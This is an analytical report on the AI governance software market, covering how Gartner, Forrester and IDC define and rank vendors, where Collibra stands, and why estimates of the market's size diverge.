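# The AI governance software market around Collibra: analyst categories, market size and buyers

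## What AI governance software does and how Gartner defines the category

AI governance software keeps a register of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems an organisation uses, guides staff through assessing each system's risks, applies company policy and stores evidence that an auditor or regulator may later ask for. Vendors usually call a product that does all of this an AI governance platform.

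The register matters because large companies lose track of the AI they use. Their data scientists build models, purchased software comes with AI built in, and employees sign up for chatbots on their own. Holistic AI, which sells one of these platforms, claims that most enterprises do not know what AI they are running. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but the research firm Gartner also recommends keeping track. Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* puts a full inventory of AI applications second in a five-step programme, straight after setting policy and deciding who is accountable.

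Collibra worked in data governance before it entered the AI governance market. Data governance means deciding what a company's data means, who is responsible for it and who may use it. Staff look up those decisions in a data catalogue, a searchable inventory of the company's databases and reports. Collibra started in Brussels in 2008, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence's *Latest Collibra News & Updates*, and now has headquarters there and in New York. Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for Data and Analytics Governance Platforms* (Raj, De Simoni and Medeiros, 2026) credits Collibra with over 700 active customers in more than 50 countries, and Collibra says its customers include 78 of the Fortune 500. Both figures cover the whole platform, so the number of customers who use it to govern AI is presumably smaller.

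For AI, Collibra has a module, Collibra AI Governance, and a newer product, the AI Command Center. Raj and colleagues describe the module as a governed model registry. It documents a company's models, including those from third parties or inside other software, and automates part of the checking against regulations. The Command Center, launched on 6 May 2026 according to Collibra's *Newsroom*, is for agents, AI systems that take actions in other software instead of only answering questions. Collibra says it shows which systems and agents are live, who owns them, how they reach decisions and where their behaviour is drifting, so that staff can step in. More than 40 companies tried it in a private preview. A partner, the startup Giskard, supplies the tests of agents' behaviour. The MCP Server, a separate component used by more than 100 customers, gives agents definitions and other business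 context from Collibra's platform.

### Why buyers start from an analyst's category

Gartner sells research to companies that buy technology. Its analysts divide software into markets, define each one, list its required features, and name vendors that fit. Of the two main formats, a Market Guide covers emerging products and a Magic Quadrant evaluates established vendors, according to *Analyst Report* (2025) by the AI security vendor Mindgard. The Magic Quadrant is a chart that places each vendor by its ability to execute and the completeness of its vision.

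Gartner's category appeals to buyers mostly because a compliance officer cannot talk to every vendor and needs a shorter list. In a passage that Holistic AI reproduces, Gartner's analysts count over 100 vendors marketing AI governance capabilities and conclude that few of the products meet the full needs of a large enterprise. Gartner's *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, a page on the firm's review site, lists 54 products. Gartner evaluated 13 vendors in the first Magic Quadrant for the category, few enough for a compliance officer to talk to them all with some effort.

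It is hard to know how many shortlists start this way, but vendors act as if many do. In a press release about its own honourable mention, Trustible (2026) told buyers that analyst recognition matters in an emerging category. Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* is a web page that offers free copies of a Gartner guide that names Monitaur. Gartner states in its standard disclaimer that it does not advise buyers to select only the highest-rated vendors. The definition of a category also determines which vendors are left off the list, and Collibra is not among the 13, despite its data customers.

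### AI TRiSM, the framework behind the category

The AI governance platform grew out of an older Gartner idea, AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM). AI TRiSM became widely known in October 2022, when Gartner (2022) named it one of ten strategic technology trends for 2023. Gartner supported the choice with a survey of organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, 41% of which had experienced an AI privacy breach or security incident. Organisations that actively managed AI risk also got more of their projects into production, but this is a correlation and may arise because well-run companies do both.

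Gartner was using the name AI TRiSM by 1 September 2021, the date of a Market Guide in which HPE, the computer maker, publicised its place. Gartner then described a loose collection of software segments and told buyers to expect to combine several specialised tools, since most AI platforms would not cover everything. The guide's first-named author, Avivah Litan, started the firm's coverage of the subject, according to Gartner (*Avivah Litan*).

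By the February 2025 edition, the collection had become four layers, with AI governance at the top. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) assigns organisation-wide policies and accountability to this layer, and Palo Alto Networks' *A Guide to AI TRiSM* also places the inventory, documentation and continuous assurance there. Gartner notes that these functions work offline, away from the live traffic between users and models.

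Software in the second layer, AI runtime inspection and enforcement, monitors models, applications and agents while they run for anomalies, policy violations and attacks. It can also act on what it finds. *Demystifying AI TRiSM*, an account of the framework by the security vendor PointGuard AI, gives the example of automatically blocking a data leak.

Information governance underlies these and controls what data an AI system can reach. Staff classify content, set access rules and decide how long to keep records. If access rules are too loose, an AI office assistant could answer an employee's question about a colleague from a payroll file it should not be able to open, without any attack taking place. In a forecast that Monitaur reproduces, Gartner expected internal violations of this general kind, rather than malicious attacks, to cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions through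 2026.

The lowest layer, infrastructure and stack, is ordinary endpoint, network and cloud security for the machines on which AI runs. (Some accounts, PointGuard AI's among them, count traditional technology protection as a fifth layer underneath.)

Gartner regards the top two layers as new to AI and the lower two as traditional technology applied to AI. It also saw the top two becoming a separate market, though quotations differ on how fully. Daxa, another vendor, quotes the February 2025 guide as saying the two layers are "consolidating into a distinct market segment", while Monitaur's excerpt says they are doing so "in part". The "in part" version has fit later events better. Gartner did define a market that includes features from both layers, but in February 2026 it also covered much of runtime enforcement in a separate guide, the first Market Guide for Guardian Agents, which Bigeye's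 *AI TRiSM explained* (2026) describes as the runtime enforcement arm of AI TRiSM for agents.

### How the AI governance platform became a separate market

The required features changed when AI governance platforms split off from AI TRiSM as a new category. The February 2025 guidance required four features of AI TRiSM products. IBM's *What is AI TRiSM?* lists three of them, a catalogue of AI systems, a map of the data they use and continuous evaluation of their performance, and Mindgard adds the fourth, enforcement at runtime. Gartner published its first guide to the new market on 4 November 2025. Monitaur's *2025 Gartner® Market Guide to AI Governance Platforms* notes that the guide distinguishes these platforms from governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software and from the platforms on which data scientists build models.

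The new guide lists eight mandatory features. The catalogue, data map and runtime enforcement remain from the earlier four. Continuous evaluation is no longer a separate feature; instead, the platform stores test results and connects to the monitoring tools that produce them. The additions are mostly administrative and cover approvals, audit trails, evidence, regulatory content and connections to other software. With these changes, Gartner shifted the category somewhat from security towards compliance.

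In its November definition, Gartner describes an AI governance platform as a tool for keeping an organisation in line with regulations, industry standards and its own policies, across common principles of responsible AI. The platform must cover AI that the organisation built, AI inside purchased applications and AI that employees bring with them.

Gartner published the first Magic Quadrant on 16 June 2026 and its companion report, *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a day later. The companion report shortens the definition to software for centrally defining, approving and enforcing responsible AI policies across use cases, applications and agents, and it scores products on 13 capabilities. Eight of these correspond closely to the November features, and the other five are dynamic risk scoring, usage reporting, value tracking, a business-friendly interface and ease of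 implementation. The category seems to have absorbed two functions that Gartner previously placed outside it. In November, Gartner treated AI discovery tools and tools for tracking the return on AI projects as separate products that a platform might connect to. By June, it counted discovery and value tracking as capabilities of the platform itself, so a vendor that met the November definition could fall short in June.

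### The eight features at work on a credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank wants a machine-learning model to score applicants for personal loans.

The lending department starts by registering the model in the **AI inventory**. The entry records the model's purpose, algorithm, data sources, version, owner and status, which is "in development" for now.

**Risk management and regulations** comes next. The platform holds a library of laws, standards and known risks, and the bank's answers to a questionnaire determine which of them apply. Deciding who gets credit is a high-risk use of AI under the EU AI Act, and the bank's own responsible AI policy also applies. The result is a list of risks for the team to address, and bias will be near the top.

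**Data usage mapping** links the model to the data behind it, such as ten years of repayment records and a file from a credit bureau. If the file contains postcodes, a reviewer can see that and ask whether the model uses them as a stand-in for ethnicity.

The platform's **workflow and approvals** feature then sends the model to the bank's validators, lawyers and security staff, and shows the committee that makes the final decision who has signed. **Evidence collection** stores what the reviewers relied on: the comparison of approval rates between groups, the security test, and a note of what the team changed after a poor result in the first comparison.

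Most of that material comes from other software, which is why **interoperability** is needed. The bias results may come from a testing tool, and the history of the repayment data may come from the bank's data governance platform. Later, a monitoring tool will show whether the model's accuracy is falling.

Once the model is live, **automated policy compliance and enforcement at runtime** takes over. The committee approved it for personal loans. Six months on, the mortgage team starts sending it mortgage applications, and the platform blocks the requests and alerts the owner. (Gartner includes a check that a system is keeping to its approved use among the guardrails for this feature.)

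The **audit** feature has logged all of this. When an auditor asks who approved the third version of the model and which tests they based the approval on, the compliance officer can export the log and the stored evidence.

Only one of the eight features operates mainly while the model is making decisions, and people in the industry disagree about how much that feature matters. Gartner's *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* argues that policies and training establish what an organisation intends but cannot verify what a system does in operation. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, Trustible's chief technology officer, said in the company's press release that the challenge "isn't about monitoring models in production" but about how an organisation decides which AI to deploy and under what oversight.

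Gamino-Cheong has a decent case for the loan model, because it does one narrow thing and the bank could find most of its likely faults before launch. An agent that can send emails and change customer records is harder, because nobody can review all its possible actions in advance. Felix Van de Maele, Collibra's chief executive, makes this argument in an interview reported in *Collibra brings runtime governance to enterprise AI agents* (Gayton, 2026). He says companies used to rely on the judgement of people in the middle of a process, and with agents those people are gone. So the value of runtime enforcement depends a lot on how many agents a company runs. In a survey by Collibra and the Harris Poll, 91% of technology decision makers said their organisations were developing or rolling out agents, but "developing" can mean a pilot that affects nothing important.

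### How it differs from GRC and data governance software

Companies use GRC software to track risks, controls and audits of every kind. It could handle a fair part of the bank's case, including the questionnaire, the sign-offs and the stored evidence. But it would not normally record which tables the model was trained on, and it could not block the mortgage requests. In practice, the two categories overlap. Gartner's review page for AI governance platforms lists Optro and LogicGate Risk Cloud, which both describe themselves as GRC products.

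Gartner's *Data and Analytics Governance Platforms* defines Collibra's home category as a set of capabilities that business staff use to develop policies for data and enforce them across the company's systems. This closely resembles the definition for AI governance, but "enforcement" has a different meaning. In data governance, it is largely the work of data stewards, employees who maintain agreed definitions, trace where data came from and manage the rules attached to it. In AI governance, it includes software that intervenes in a running system.

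Gartner's two feature lists, side by side, give roughly this picture:

| Required of an AI governance platform | What a data governance platform typically has | What it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI inventory | A data catalogue, sometimes with versions of AI models | Entries for use cases, agents and AI inside purchased software |
| Data usage mapping | Lineage, the record of data's path from source to endpoint, including AI models | Little |
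| Workflow and approvals | Workflows and tasks for data owners and stewards | Sign-off steps for AI risk and security |
| Interoperability | Connectors that exchange descriptions of data | Links to AI testing, monitoring and security tools |
| Audit | Some auditing of access to data | A log of each AI system's life cycle |
| Evidence collection | Documentation of data and policies | Bias, security and validation results |
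| Risk management and regulations | Data policies and business rules | Content on AI laws and AI-specific risks |
| Runtime enforcement | Rules and access controls on data | Guardrails on live models and agents |

The functions in the upper rows mostly extend what a catalogue vendor already sells. Those in the last two rows require new capabilities, and Raj and colleagues found gaps in the products of several of Collibra's data governance rivals. Precisely and Ataccama had no ready-made policy engine for AI-specific regulations such as the EU AI Act, and OvalEdge offered no risk assessment or bias detection for models. IBM has a separate product for AI governance, watsonx.governance, which shares a metadata layer with its data governance software.

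Collibra's regulatory content is more developed than that of those three. Its AI Governance module already automates some compliance checks, and the Command Center launch added assessment templates for agents. The two recent acquisitions that Raj and colleagues report, Deasy Labs for unstructured data and Raito for data access, strengthen the data side.

Collibra's runtime enforcement is less certain. In the launch announcement, Collibra promises "real-time automated control over agentic AI", but the functions it describes are mostly monitoring, tracing and alerting people in time to intervene. By late September 2026, Gayton was reporting on more runtime products, including Agent Contracts and Guardian Agents. The latter has the same name as a market Gartner had defined in February. The Command Center had gone on the market only about six weeks before Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant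 for AI governance platforms.

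## How Gartner, Forrester and IDC rank the vendors, and where Collibra stands

Of the three largest technology research firms, only Forrester is confirmed to have ranked Collibra in AI governance. It rated Collibra a Strong Performer in 2025, one band below Leader. Gartner did not include Collibra in its 2026 ranking, and it is unclear whether IDC assessed it. All three firms also rank data governance software or something close to it, and each rates Collibra a Leader there.

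### Gartner's Magic Quadrant and Critical Capabilities

The vertical axis of Gartner's chart, ability to execute, covers a vendor's current product, finances, sales and customer experience. The horizontal axis, completeness of vision, covers how well the vendor understands the market and what it plans to do next. Leaders are high on both axes and Niche Players are low on both. Challengers execute well but have a less complete vision, while Visionaries have a more complete vision but execute less well.

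OneTrust, one of the 13 vendors, has published the June 2026 chart with a description. IBM is highest and furthest to the right. The other two Leaders, ServiceNow and Truyo, are some way below it. Holistic AI is the only Challenger, close to the Leaders quadrant. OneTrust, Airia and ModelOp form a group in the upper part of the Visionaries quadrant, with Credo AI and Monitaur lower down. SAP is the highest of the Niche Players, above Relyance AI, Cranium AI and Saidot.

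Gartner's public summary does not list the requirements for getting onto the chart. Monitaur's *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* reports that only 13 companies met them. Gartner can give an honourable mention to a vendor it leaves off the chart, as it did with Trustible and possibly others. Neither Gartner nor Collibra seems to have publicly explained Collibra's absence.

Absence from a ranking is not, on its own, good evidence that a product is weak. Microsoft Purview got only an honourable mention in Gartner's 2025 Magic Quadrant for data governance because it went on general sale in September 2024, after the 1 June cutoff. Gartner still considered it a strong competitor, according to Spotlight, a service that summarises analyst reports.

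Gartner seems to see Collibra mainly as a data company. *Collibra Platform*, a page on Gartner's review site, places the product in two markets, metadata management (software for describing and cataloguing data) and data governance, but not in AI governance.

The companion Critical Capabilities report judges only the product, whereas the Magic Quadrant judges the whole company. Gartner's analysts weight the 13 capability scores differently for four use cases, which reflect different kinds of buyer: AI risk and compliance, AI security, AI governance operations, and AI agent governance. A product with excellent audit trails but weak protection against attacks could therefore rank near the top for AI risk and compliance and near the bottom for AI security.

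Holistic AI reports that it scored highest of the 13 products for risk and compliance, with 3.90 out of 5. It also reports placing in the top three for agent governance, with 3.81, and first for discovering and registering AI systems. Holistic AI, a Challenger, therefore beat all three Leaders in the use case it believes most enterprises are buying for today, though it has a commercial interest in that view. A buyer concerned mainly with audits would probably learn more from the use-case scores than from the quadrant. Even the top score of 3.90 is not very high, which fits Gartner's view that few of the products meet all of a large enterprise's needs.

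### Forrester's Wave

Forrester's Wave on AI governance solutions, published in the third quarter of 2025, covered ten vendors. According to Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave™: AI Governance Solutions, Q3 2025*, a vendor needed a product on sale that supported a company's whole AI governance programme. Forrester's enterprise clients also had to mention the vendor often, and other vendors had to regard it as a competitor. The last two rules favour well-known companies, so a good product from an obscure startup could easily be left out. Vendors could also decline to take part, and Forrester ignored anything released after 14 May 2025.

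The analysts scored each vendor on 19 criteria, which Collibra lists in full. Thirteen cover the current offering, including the catalogue of AI assets, policy management, audits against regulations and company policy, testing, monitoring, data governance and the user interface. The other six cover strategy: vision, innovation, roadmap, partners, adoption, and the flexibility and transparency of pricing. Current offering and strategy are the two axes of Forrester's chart, and they roughly correspond to execution and vision on Gartner's. But Forrester counts adoption under strategy, while Gartner would treat a vendor's success with customers as execution.

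IBM and Credo AI were both Leaders. Credo AI, a specialist in AI governance, got the top score of 5 on 12 of the 19 criteria, including the asset catalogue, policy management and both kinds of audit. The seven criteria on which it does not claim a 5 include data governance and three that concern AI already in operation: running models in production, observing their behaviour and monitoring how much people use them.

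Collibra did well on data governance. Michele Goetz, the Wave's lead author, wrote that Collibra's catalogue and data governance functions form a strong bridge between data and AI, and called the sharing of governance records across the two "a standout feature". For example, if a bank has already recorded in Collibra who owns its repayment data and what the quality rules are, the team building a credit model on that data can attach those records to the model's entry instead of writing them again. The reference customers Forrester consulted liked having a single view of their AI assets and being able to reuse approved ones.

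Forrester also credited Collibra with moving early into data cataloguing, governance and monitoring, partly by buying OwlDQ, a data quality company. Forrester thought Collibra's existing partnerships would help the company sell AI governance, and that moving into AI was logical for a vendor whose customers are chief data officers. Collibra chose these excerpts, which do not include Forrester's reasons for keeping it out of the Leader band.

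Forrester concluded that having started with governance as a core mission was the strongest predictor of a complete product, and it advised buyers to look at what a vendor did before entering this market. It distinguished companies that came from compliance, security or data governance from newcomers founded to govern AI. Of the two Leaders, Credo AI fits the claim and IBM, which sold computers for decades before this market existed, does not. Collibra could be classed either way, because its business has been governance from the start, but of data rather than AI. The sample had ten vendors, so the rule is best treated as the analysts' impression of the market.

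The 2025 Wave still appears to be Forrester's latest scored comparison of AI governance products. In the second quarter of 2026, Forrester published an overview of a neighbouring market, responsible AI solutions, that names 30 notable vendors. RecordPoint's *Responsible AI fails without a governed data layer* says the overview maps nine use cases and 15 functions. Airia (2026) reports that Forrester identified real-time correction of agents' behaviour across several systems as the market's top disruptor. If Forrester gives such correction more weight in its next Wave, Collibra will need to do well on both runtime control and its catalogue.

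### IDC's MarketScape

IDC cast the widest net, with 20 vendors. Its analysts, Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy (2025), in *IDC MarketScape*, published the following entry conditions:

- The product has been on sale, and customers have been buying it, for at least a year. It can be a single product family or a suite of services.
- The vendor operates in North America and at least one other region.
- At least 25 customers worldwide use the platform.
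- The platform governs traditional machine learning, generative AI and agents, though some of this could still be on the vendor's roadmap for 2025.

Twenty-five customers is a low threshold for a worldwide ranking, which suggests the market was young in late 2025. Because IDC also accepted roadmaps, a vendor could be included before it had shipped everything IDC was assessing.

IDC's chart plots vendors' present capabilities on the vertical axis and how well their strategies match what customers will need in three to five years on the horizontal axis. Unlike the other two firms, IDC uses the size of each vendor's marker to show its market share. IDC bases the scores on surveys and interviews with vendors, public information and the experience of users.

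Microsoft is a Leader for a combination of four products: Azure AI Foundry for building and running models, Purview for data governance, Entra for identity and access, and Defender for security. Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy praise how closely the four work together but warn that this could lock customers in. In the same document, they tell buyers to avoid vendors tightly coupled to a single cloud provider. This doesn't quite contradict Microsoft's ranking, because they credit the company with progress on working across clouds. Still, a company that runs most of its AI on Amazon's cloud should probably give the warning more weight than the Leader ranking.

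Dataiku, which sells a platform for analytics and for building AI, is another Leader. Berman (2026) explains in *Dataiku named a Leader for Unified AI Governance in IDC Marketscape 2025-2026* that its software checks each project against company policy and blocks its release into production until the required people have signed. This kind of enforcement is easier for a vendor whose customers build their models on its platform, because a vendor that only keeps the register has to connect to someone else's release process.

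IDC's public excerpt profiles only Microsoft, so it doesn't show whether Collibra was among the 20 vendors assessed. Collibra does not seem to have announced a place. It did announce a second-band result from Forrester, so its silence is weak evidence that IDC did not assess it.

### Collibra in the data rankings

Collibra's record in data governance is much stronger. Forrester's Wave on data governance, also from the third quarter of 2025, compared 13 vendors on 28 criteria and named Collibra a Leader. Collibra's *IDC MarketScape* announces that IDC named the company a Leader in its 2026 assessment of data intelligence platforms, which help companies find and understand their data. Gartner has named Collibra a Leader in every edition of its Magic Quadrant for data and analytics governance platforms.

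In 2026, Collibra announced a Leader place in those editions for the "second consecutive year" and then for the "third consecutive year". Both claims are correct, though "third consecutive edition" would be more exact, because Gartner published the first edition on 7 January 2025, the second on 6 January 2026 and the third on 12 November 2026. Actian (2026), another vendor, also announced a place in the November edition. Collibra (2026) also uses "third consecutive year" for its Market Leader rating from BARC, a smaller analyst firm, which ranked no data intelligence vendor above Collibra in 2026.

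Some of the praise for Collibra in these data rankings is for AI governance. IDC lists three strengths for Collibra, including leadership in AI governance and in supplying context to agents. Collibra says Gartner's January 2026 edition cited the platform's value as a controlled inventory of AI. But five months later, Gartner did not include Collibra in its ranking of AI governance platforms.

These judgements are compatible because the competitors are different. In a data ranking, analysts compare Collibra's AI functions with those of other data vendors, some of which have clear gaps there. The standard is higher when the competitors are Credo AI or IBM. Calling Collibra a "leader in AI governance" can therefore be fair among data catalogues but mislead a buyer who is comparing it with specialists.

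### Why the three firms disagree

The results for five vendors look like this. "Unclear" means that the vendor may or may not be in the full report.

| Vendor | Forrester, Q3 2025 | IDC, December 2025 | Gartner, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collibra | Strong Performer | Unclear | Not among the 13 |
| IBM | Leader | Unclear | Leader |
| Credo AI | Leader | Unclear | Visionary |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Leader | Not among the 13 |
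| Holistic AI | Unclear | Unclear | Challenger |

Forrester and Gartner more or less agree about Credo AI's vision. Forrester gave it full marks, and Gartner named it a Visionary. They differ on how well the company is doing now. Forrester's Goetz wrote that Credo AI had the highest adoption rate among large global enterprises, while Gartner placed it towards the bottom of its quadrant on ability to execute.

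The criteria may explain part of the gap. One of Gartner's four use cases is AI security, and Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* argues that governance and security are separate disciplines. Credo AI wants a governance platform to take in signals from security tools and let those tools block attacks. That design is defensible, but it will tend to lose points wherever Gartner scores security. Competitors also had a year between the two assessments to catch up.

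Microsoft's results depend more on how each firm defines its category. IDC accepted suites, so Microsoft could enter four products that together cover the whole life of a model. Gartner keeps its category separate from model-building platforms, and Azure AI Foundry is largely one of those. Microsoft therefore fits IDC's category better than Gartner's, although Gartner has not publicly said this is why it left Microsoft out.

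Forrester scored data governance as a separate criterion, while the closest item on Gartner's list is data usage mapping, which is narrower. Forrester's cut-off date was almost a year before Collibra launched the AI Command Center, its main product for agents. Collibra's only confirmed rating in AI governance therefore doesn't cover that product, and could now be too low, or too high if the specialists improved faster.

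The firms' labels are not equivalent. Gartner lists Monitaur as a Visionary, Forrester named it the only "Customer Favorite" in one of its Waves, and Chartis Research, which specialises in risk technology, ranks it as the overall category leader. All three labels can be true of the same product, and a vendor can choose which to feature most prominently on its website.

### Reviews, publicity and vendors' money

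Buyers could check the analysts' rankings against customer reviews, but there are not many yet. In June 2026, none of the AI governance products shown on Gartner's review site had more than 11. If a product has ten five-star reviews, a single one-star review lowers its average from 5.0 to about 4.6, which is enough to change its place in a list. Collibra's platform has 58 reviews in Gartner's data governance category, so its average there is steadier, but probably few of those customers were judging its AI functions.

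Most of what the public knows about the rankings comes from vendors that paid to republish them. This is less of a problem with the Magic Quadrant, because buyers can read the full report, including its cautions about every vendor. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* offers it to anyone who fills in a form, and so does Truyo, which mentions that the report lists both strengths and cautions for its product. The IDC excerpt covers only one vendor, and the Forrester quotations on vendors' own pages are nearly all favourable.

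Vendors also exaggerate what a placement means. On 17 June 2026, Trustible announced that Gartner had "recognized" it and wrote that analyst recognition validates a platform. On 22 July, Trustible (2026) reissued the announcement with "mentioned" in the headline. It removed the validation claim and Gartner's description of the product, and added "in our view" in several places. The new version does not explain the changes, but it describes an honourable mention more accurately. Credo AI told readers that Gartner publishes a Magic Quadrant when a market is mature, but Gartner's analysts called this market nascent in the companion report, and Ashoori and Byrd (2026), in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, described it as "still taking shape".

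A more serious criticism is that the research firms depend on money from the companies they rank. Vendors buy research and advice from them, and pay for the right to distribute favourable reports. NetScout, which makes network monitoring software, sued Gartner in 2014 after a Magic Quadrant placed it as a Challenger. It alleged that Gartner favoured vendors that spent more on its services. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020, holding that its statements were protected opinion, but that finding does not rule out bias.

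Gartner replies that it produces its insights "without input or influence from any third party". It also says that more than 23,000 vendor briefings inform its guidance, so it presumably means that vendors have no input into its conclusions, though they do supply information. The 2026 results are some evidence against the claim that vendors can simply buy a good position. SAP is much larger than Truyo and could easily outspend it, yet Gartner named SAP a Niche Player and Truyo a Leader. A subtler bias would be much harder to detect from outside. For example, large vendors can afford full-time staff to brief analysts, which could improve their scores without anyone paying for a place.

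In *The sociology of a market analysis tool* (2009), the sociologists Neil Pollock and Robin Williams focused more on how the Magic Quadrant affects a market than on whether it is biased. They argued that analysts help organise the markets they describe, because vendors and buyers both adjust to the categories. Something similar may be happening in AI governance, where Collibra's Guardian Agents share their name with a Gartner market.

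## How large the market is and why the estimates disagree

Gartner (2026) forecast in August that companies will spend about $275 million on AI governance platforms in 2026. Other firms' estimates for the same year run to more than $5 billion. The firms count different products, and they have to guess at revenue that few vendors disclose. Gartner's $275 million is about one cent for every $100 of total AI spending in 2026, which Gartner (2026) forecast in May at $2.59 trillion.

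### How analysts size a market

To estimate the market's size in a given year, an analyst decides which products belong to it, estimates how much each vendor earns from them, and adds up the results. For a forecast, the analyst applies a yearly growth rate based on assumptions about things like regulation and the spread of AI.

If a bank pays $1 million a year for a data platform that includes an AI governance module, an analyst could count the whole contract, only the module's share (perhaps $100,000), or nothing if the module is free with the platform. Across thousands of contracts, choices like this can make one estimate of the current market several times larger than another.

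Gartner (2026) analyses the sales of over a thousand vendors for its general forecasts of technology spending. The market-research firm GMI also builds its totals from company revenue, which it collects mostly in interviews. GMI's *AI Governance Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026) lists manufacturers' production volumes and customs records among its inputs. Neither has much to do with software, so GMI probably uses the same description of methods for every industry it covers.

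### Gartner's two figures for 2026

In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast spending of $492 million in 2026 and over $1 billion by 2030. An August forecast was lower, at $275 million for 2026 and $462 million for 2027. The August figures cover one segment of a $2.8 billion market for securing AI. Other segments include AI application security, AI usage control (tools that govern which AI services staff may use) and AI gateways, through which a company routes its requests to models.

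The growth rates seem to differ even more than the totals. Growing from $492 million to $1 billion in four years requires about 19% a year, or somewhat more because Gartner said spending would "surpass" $1 billion. The August segment grows 77% in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If growth stayed at 68%, the segment would reach about $780 million in 2028 and pass $1 billion in 2029.

It probably won't hold, because Gartner expects growth in the whole securing-AI market to slow to about 61% in 2028. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026), which goes through Gartner's client-only tables, gives $16.4 billion for that market in 2030. Governance platforms make up just under 10% of the market in both 2026 and 2027. At the same share, they would be worth about $1.6 billion in 2030, which is compatible with February's forecast of "over $1 billion", so the estimates really conflict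 only about 2026.

Gartner's December 2025 forecast already put securing AI at $2.8 billion for 2026, so the total did not fall. Gartner may have lowered its estimate for governance platforms between February and August, but it would then have had to raise its estimate for another segment by the same amount.

It seems more likely that the two figures count different products. Gartner's page describes the $492 million as spending on "AI governance", and so does *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a copy that insurance-canada.ca ran on 26 March. But *AI Governance Platforms Market Set to Exceed $1 Billion by 2030* (2026), a news story from the day of the release, has "AI data governance". The South African site IT-Online uses the same phrase in an otherwise almost word-for-word copy. Gartner may have corrected the wording after publication.

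The extra word "data" matters because Gartner forecasts AI data governance separately. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner 4Q25* reports that the forecast rises from $14.8 million in 2024 to $1.89 billion in 2029. AI data governance is part of Gartner's AI data category, which Gartner (2026) forecast in January would total $3.1 billion in 2026. It makes up 11% of that category in 2024 and 13% in 2029. A similar share in 2026 would be $340 million to $400 million, which is close enough to $492 million to make the idea plausible.

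The 2030 figure fits much less well, because a forecast that the market will surpass $1 billion by 2030 would be strange if AI data governance reaches $1.89 billion in 2029. Gartner's third line, AI observability and governance, is too large to be the source of either figure, at $1.3 billion in 2026.

Gartner has not published enough to settle the matter. The August figure is the safer one for the category in Gartner's Magic Quadrant, because it is labelled as AI governance platforms and listed beside the neighbouring segments. If the $492 million covers data governance for AI, it measures something closer to Collibra's main business.

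### Forrester and the market-research houses

Forrester's 2024 forecast is far higher. *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts that spending on off-the-shelf AI governance software will reach $15.8 billion by 2030. At a compound annual growth rate (CAGR) of 30%, spending would have been about $3.3 billion in 2024 and would be about $5.5 billion in 2026, which is 20 times Gartner's August figure. Forrester does not seem to have published an update.

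The number is at least consistent with Forrester's other work. Forrester expects AI governance to take 7% of AI software spending in 2030. Forrester's *Global Cybersecurity Spending To Exceed $300B By 2029* forecasts an AI software market of $194.3 billion in 2029, growing at 21.2% a year. One more year of that growth gives about $235 billion, and 7% of that is $16.5 billion. The high figure therefore seems to come from a broad definition. Forrester expects governance and risk tools for models, data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge into one product, and its count may include much of each.

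IDC's public excerpt has no dollar figure, though the market shares on its chart suggest that it has revenue estimates for clients.

Estimates from market-research firms, which sell reports on thousands of industries, mostly fall between Gartner's and Forrester's. GMI estimates the market at $1.11 billion in 2026. MarketsandMarkets' *AI Governance Market* (2025) starts its forecast at $890.6 million in 2024, and IMARC Group's *Global AI Governance Market Expected to Reach USD 5,748.6 Million by 2034* (2026) starts at $353.1 million in 2025. The 2026 column below gives all the estimates for the same year, with "about" marking figures calculated from a firm's own growth rate.

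| Source | Base year | End year | Growth a year | 2026 | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner, August 2026 | $275m (2026) | $462m (2027) | 68% | $275m | AI governance platforms |
| Gartner, February 2026 | $492m (2026) | Over $1bn (2030) | At least 19% | $492m | "AI governance", possibly data governance for AI |
| IMARC Group | $353m (2025) | $5.75bn (2034) | 35.25% | About $480m | AI governance, boundaries unclear |
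| GMI | $839m (2025) | $13.07bn (2035) | 31.4% | $1.11bn | Software and services |
| MarketsandMarkets | $891m (2024) | $5.78bn (2029) | 45.3% | About $1.9bn | Platforms, tools for running models, data privacy tools |
| Forrester | About $3.3bn (2024) | $15.8bn (2030) | 30% | About $5.5bn | Off-the-shelf AI governance software |

Newer reports have not narrowed the range. In November, AIMG (2026) forecast $12.5 billion by 2030, not far below Forrester's figure. IT-Online reports that Grand View Research forecasts only $3.59 billion for 2033, three years later.

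### The forecast Credo AI attributes to Gartner

*Credo AI Recognized in the Gartner® Market Guide for AI Governance Platforms* (Jana, 2025) attributes another estimate to Gartner, in which the market grows from $309 million in 2025 to nearly $4.8 billion by 2034, at 35.7% a year.

Neither of Gartner's 2026 releases contains the $309 million forecast, and the August table implies about $155 million for 2025, half as much. Credo AI's article quotes Gartner's forecast of compliance spending word for word and cites the guide for it, but gives the $309 million figure without a citation. Monitaur's summary of the same guide includes the compliance forecast but not the $309 million figure.

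Nine-year forecasts are more typical of market-research firms. Meticulous Research's forecast is close but not an exact match. It starts at $310.4 million in 2025 and grows 36.4% a year, which gives about $5.1 billion in 2034. My best guess is that Credo AI mistakenly credited another firm's forecast to Gartner.

The guide is for Gartner's clients and might quote an outside estimate, but the number is not safe to cite as Gartner's until someone produces the passage.

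### Why the estimates differ

Services are the easiest difference to measure, but they explain only a small part of the gap between the estimates. GMI's $839 million for 2025 includes $221 million for consulting, integration and managed operations. The remaining $618 million of software is still about four times what Gartner's August table implies for that year.

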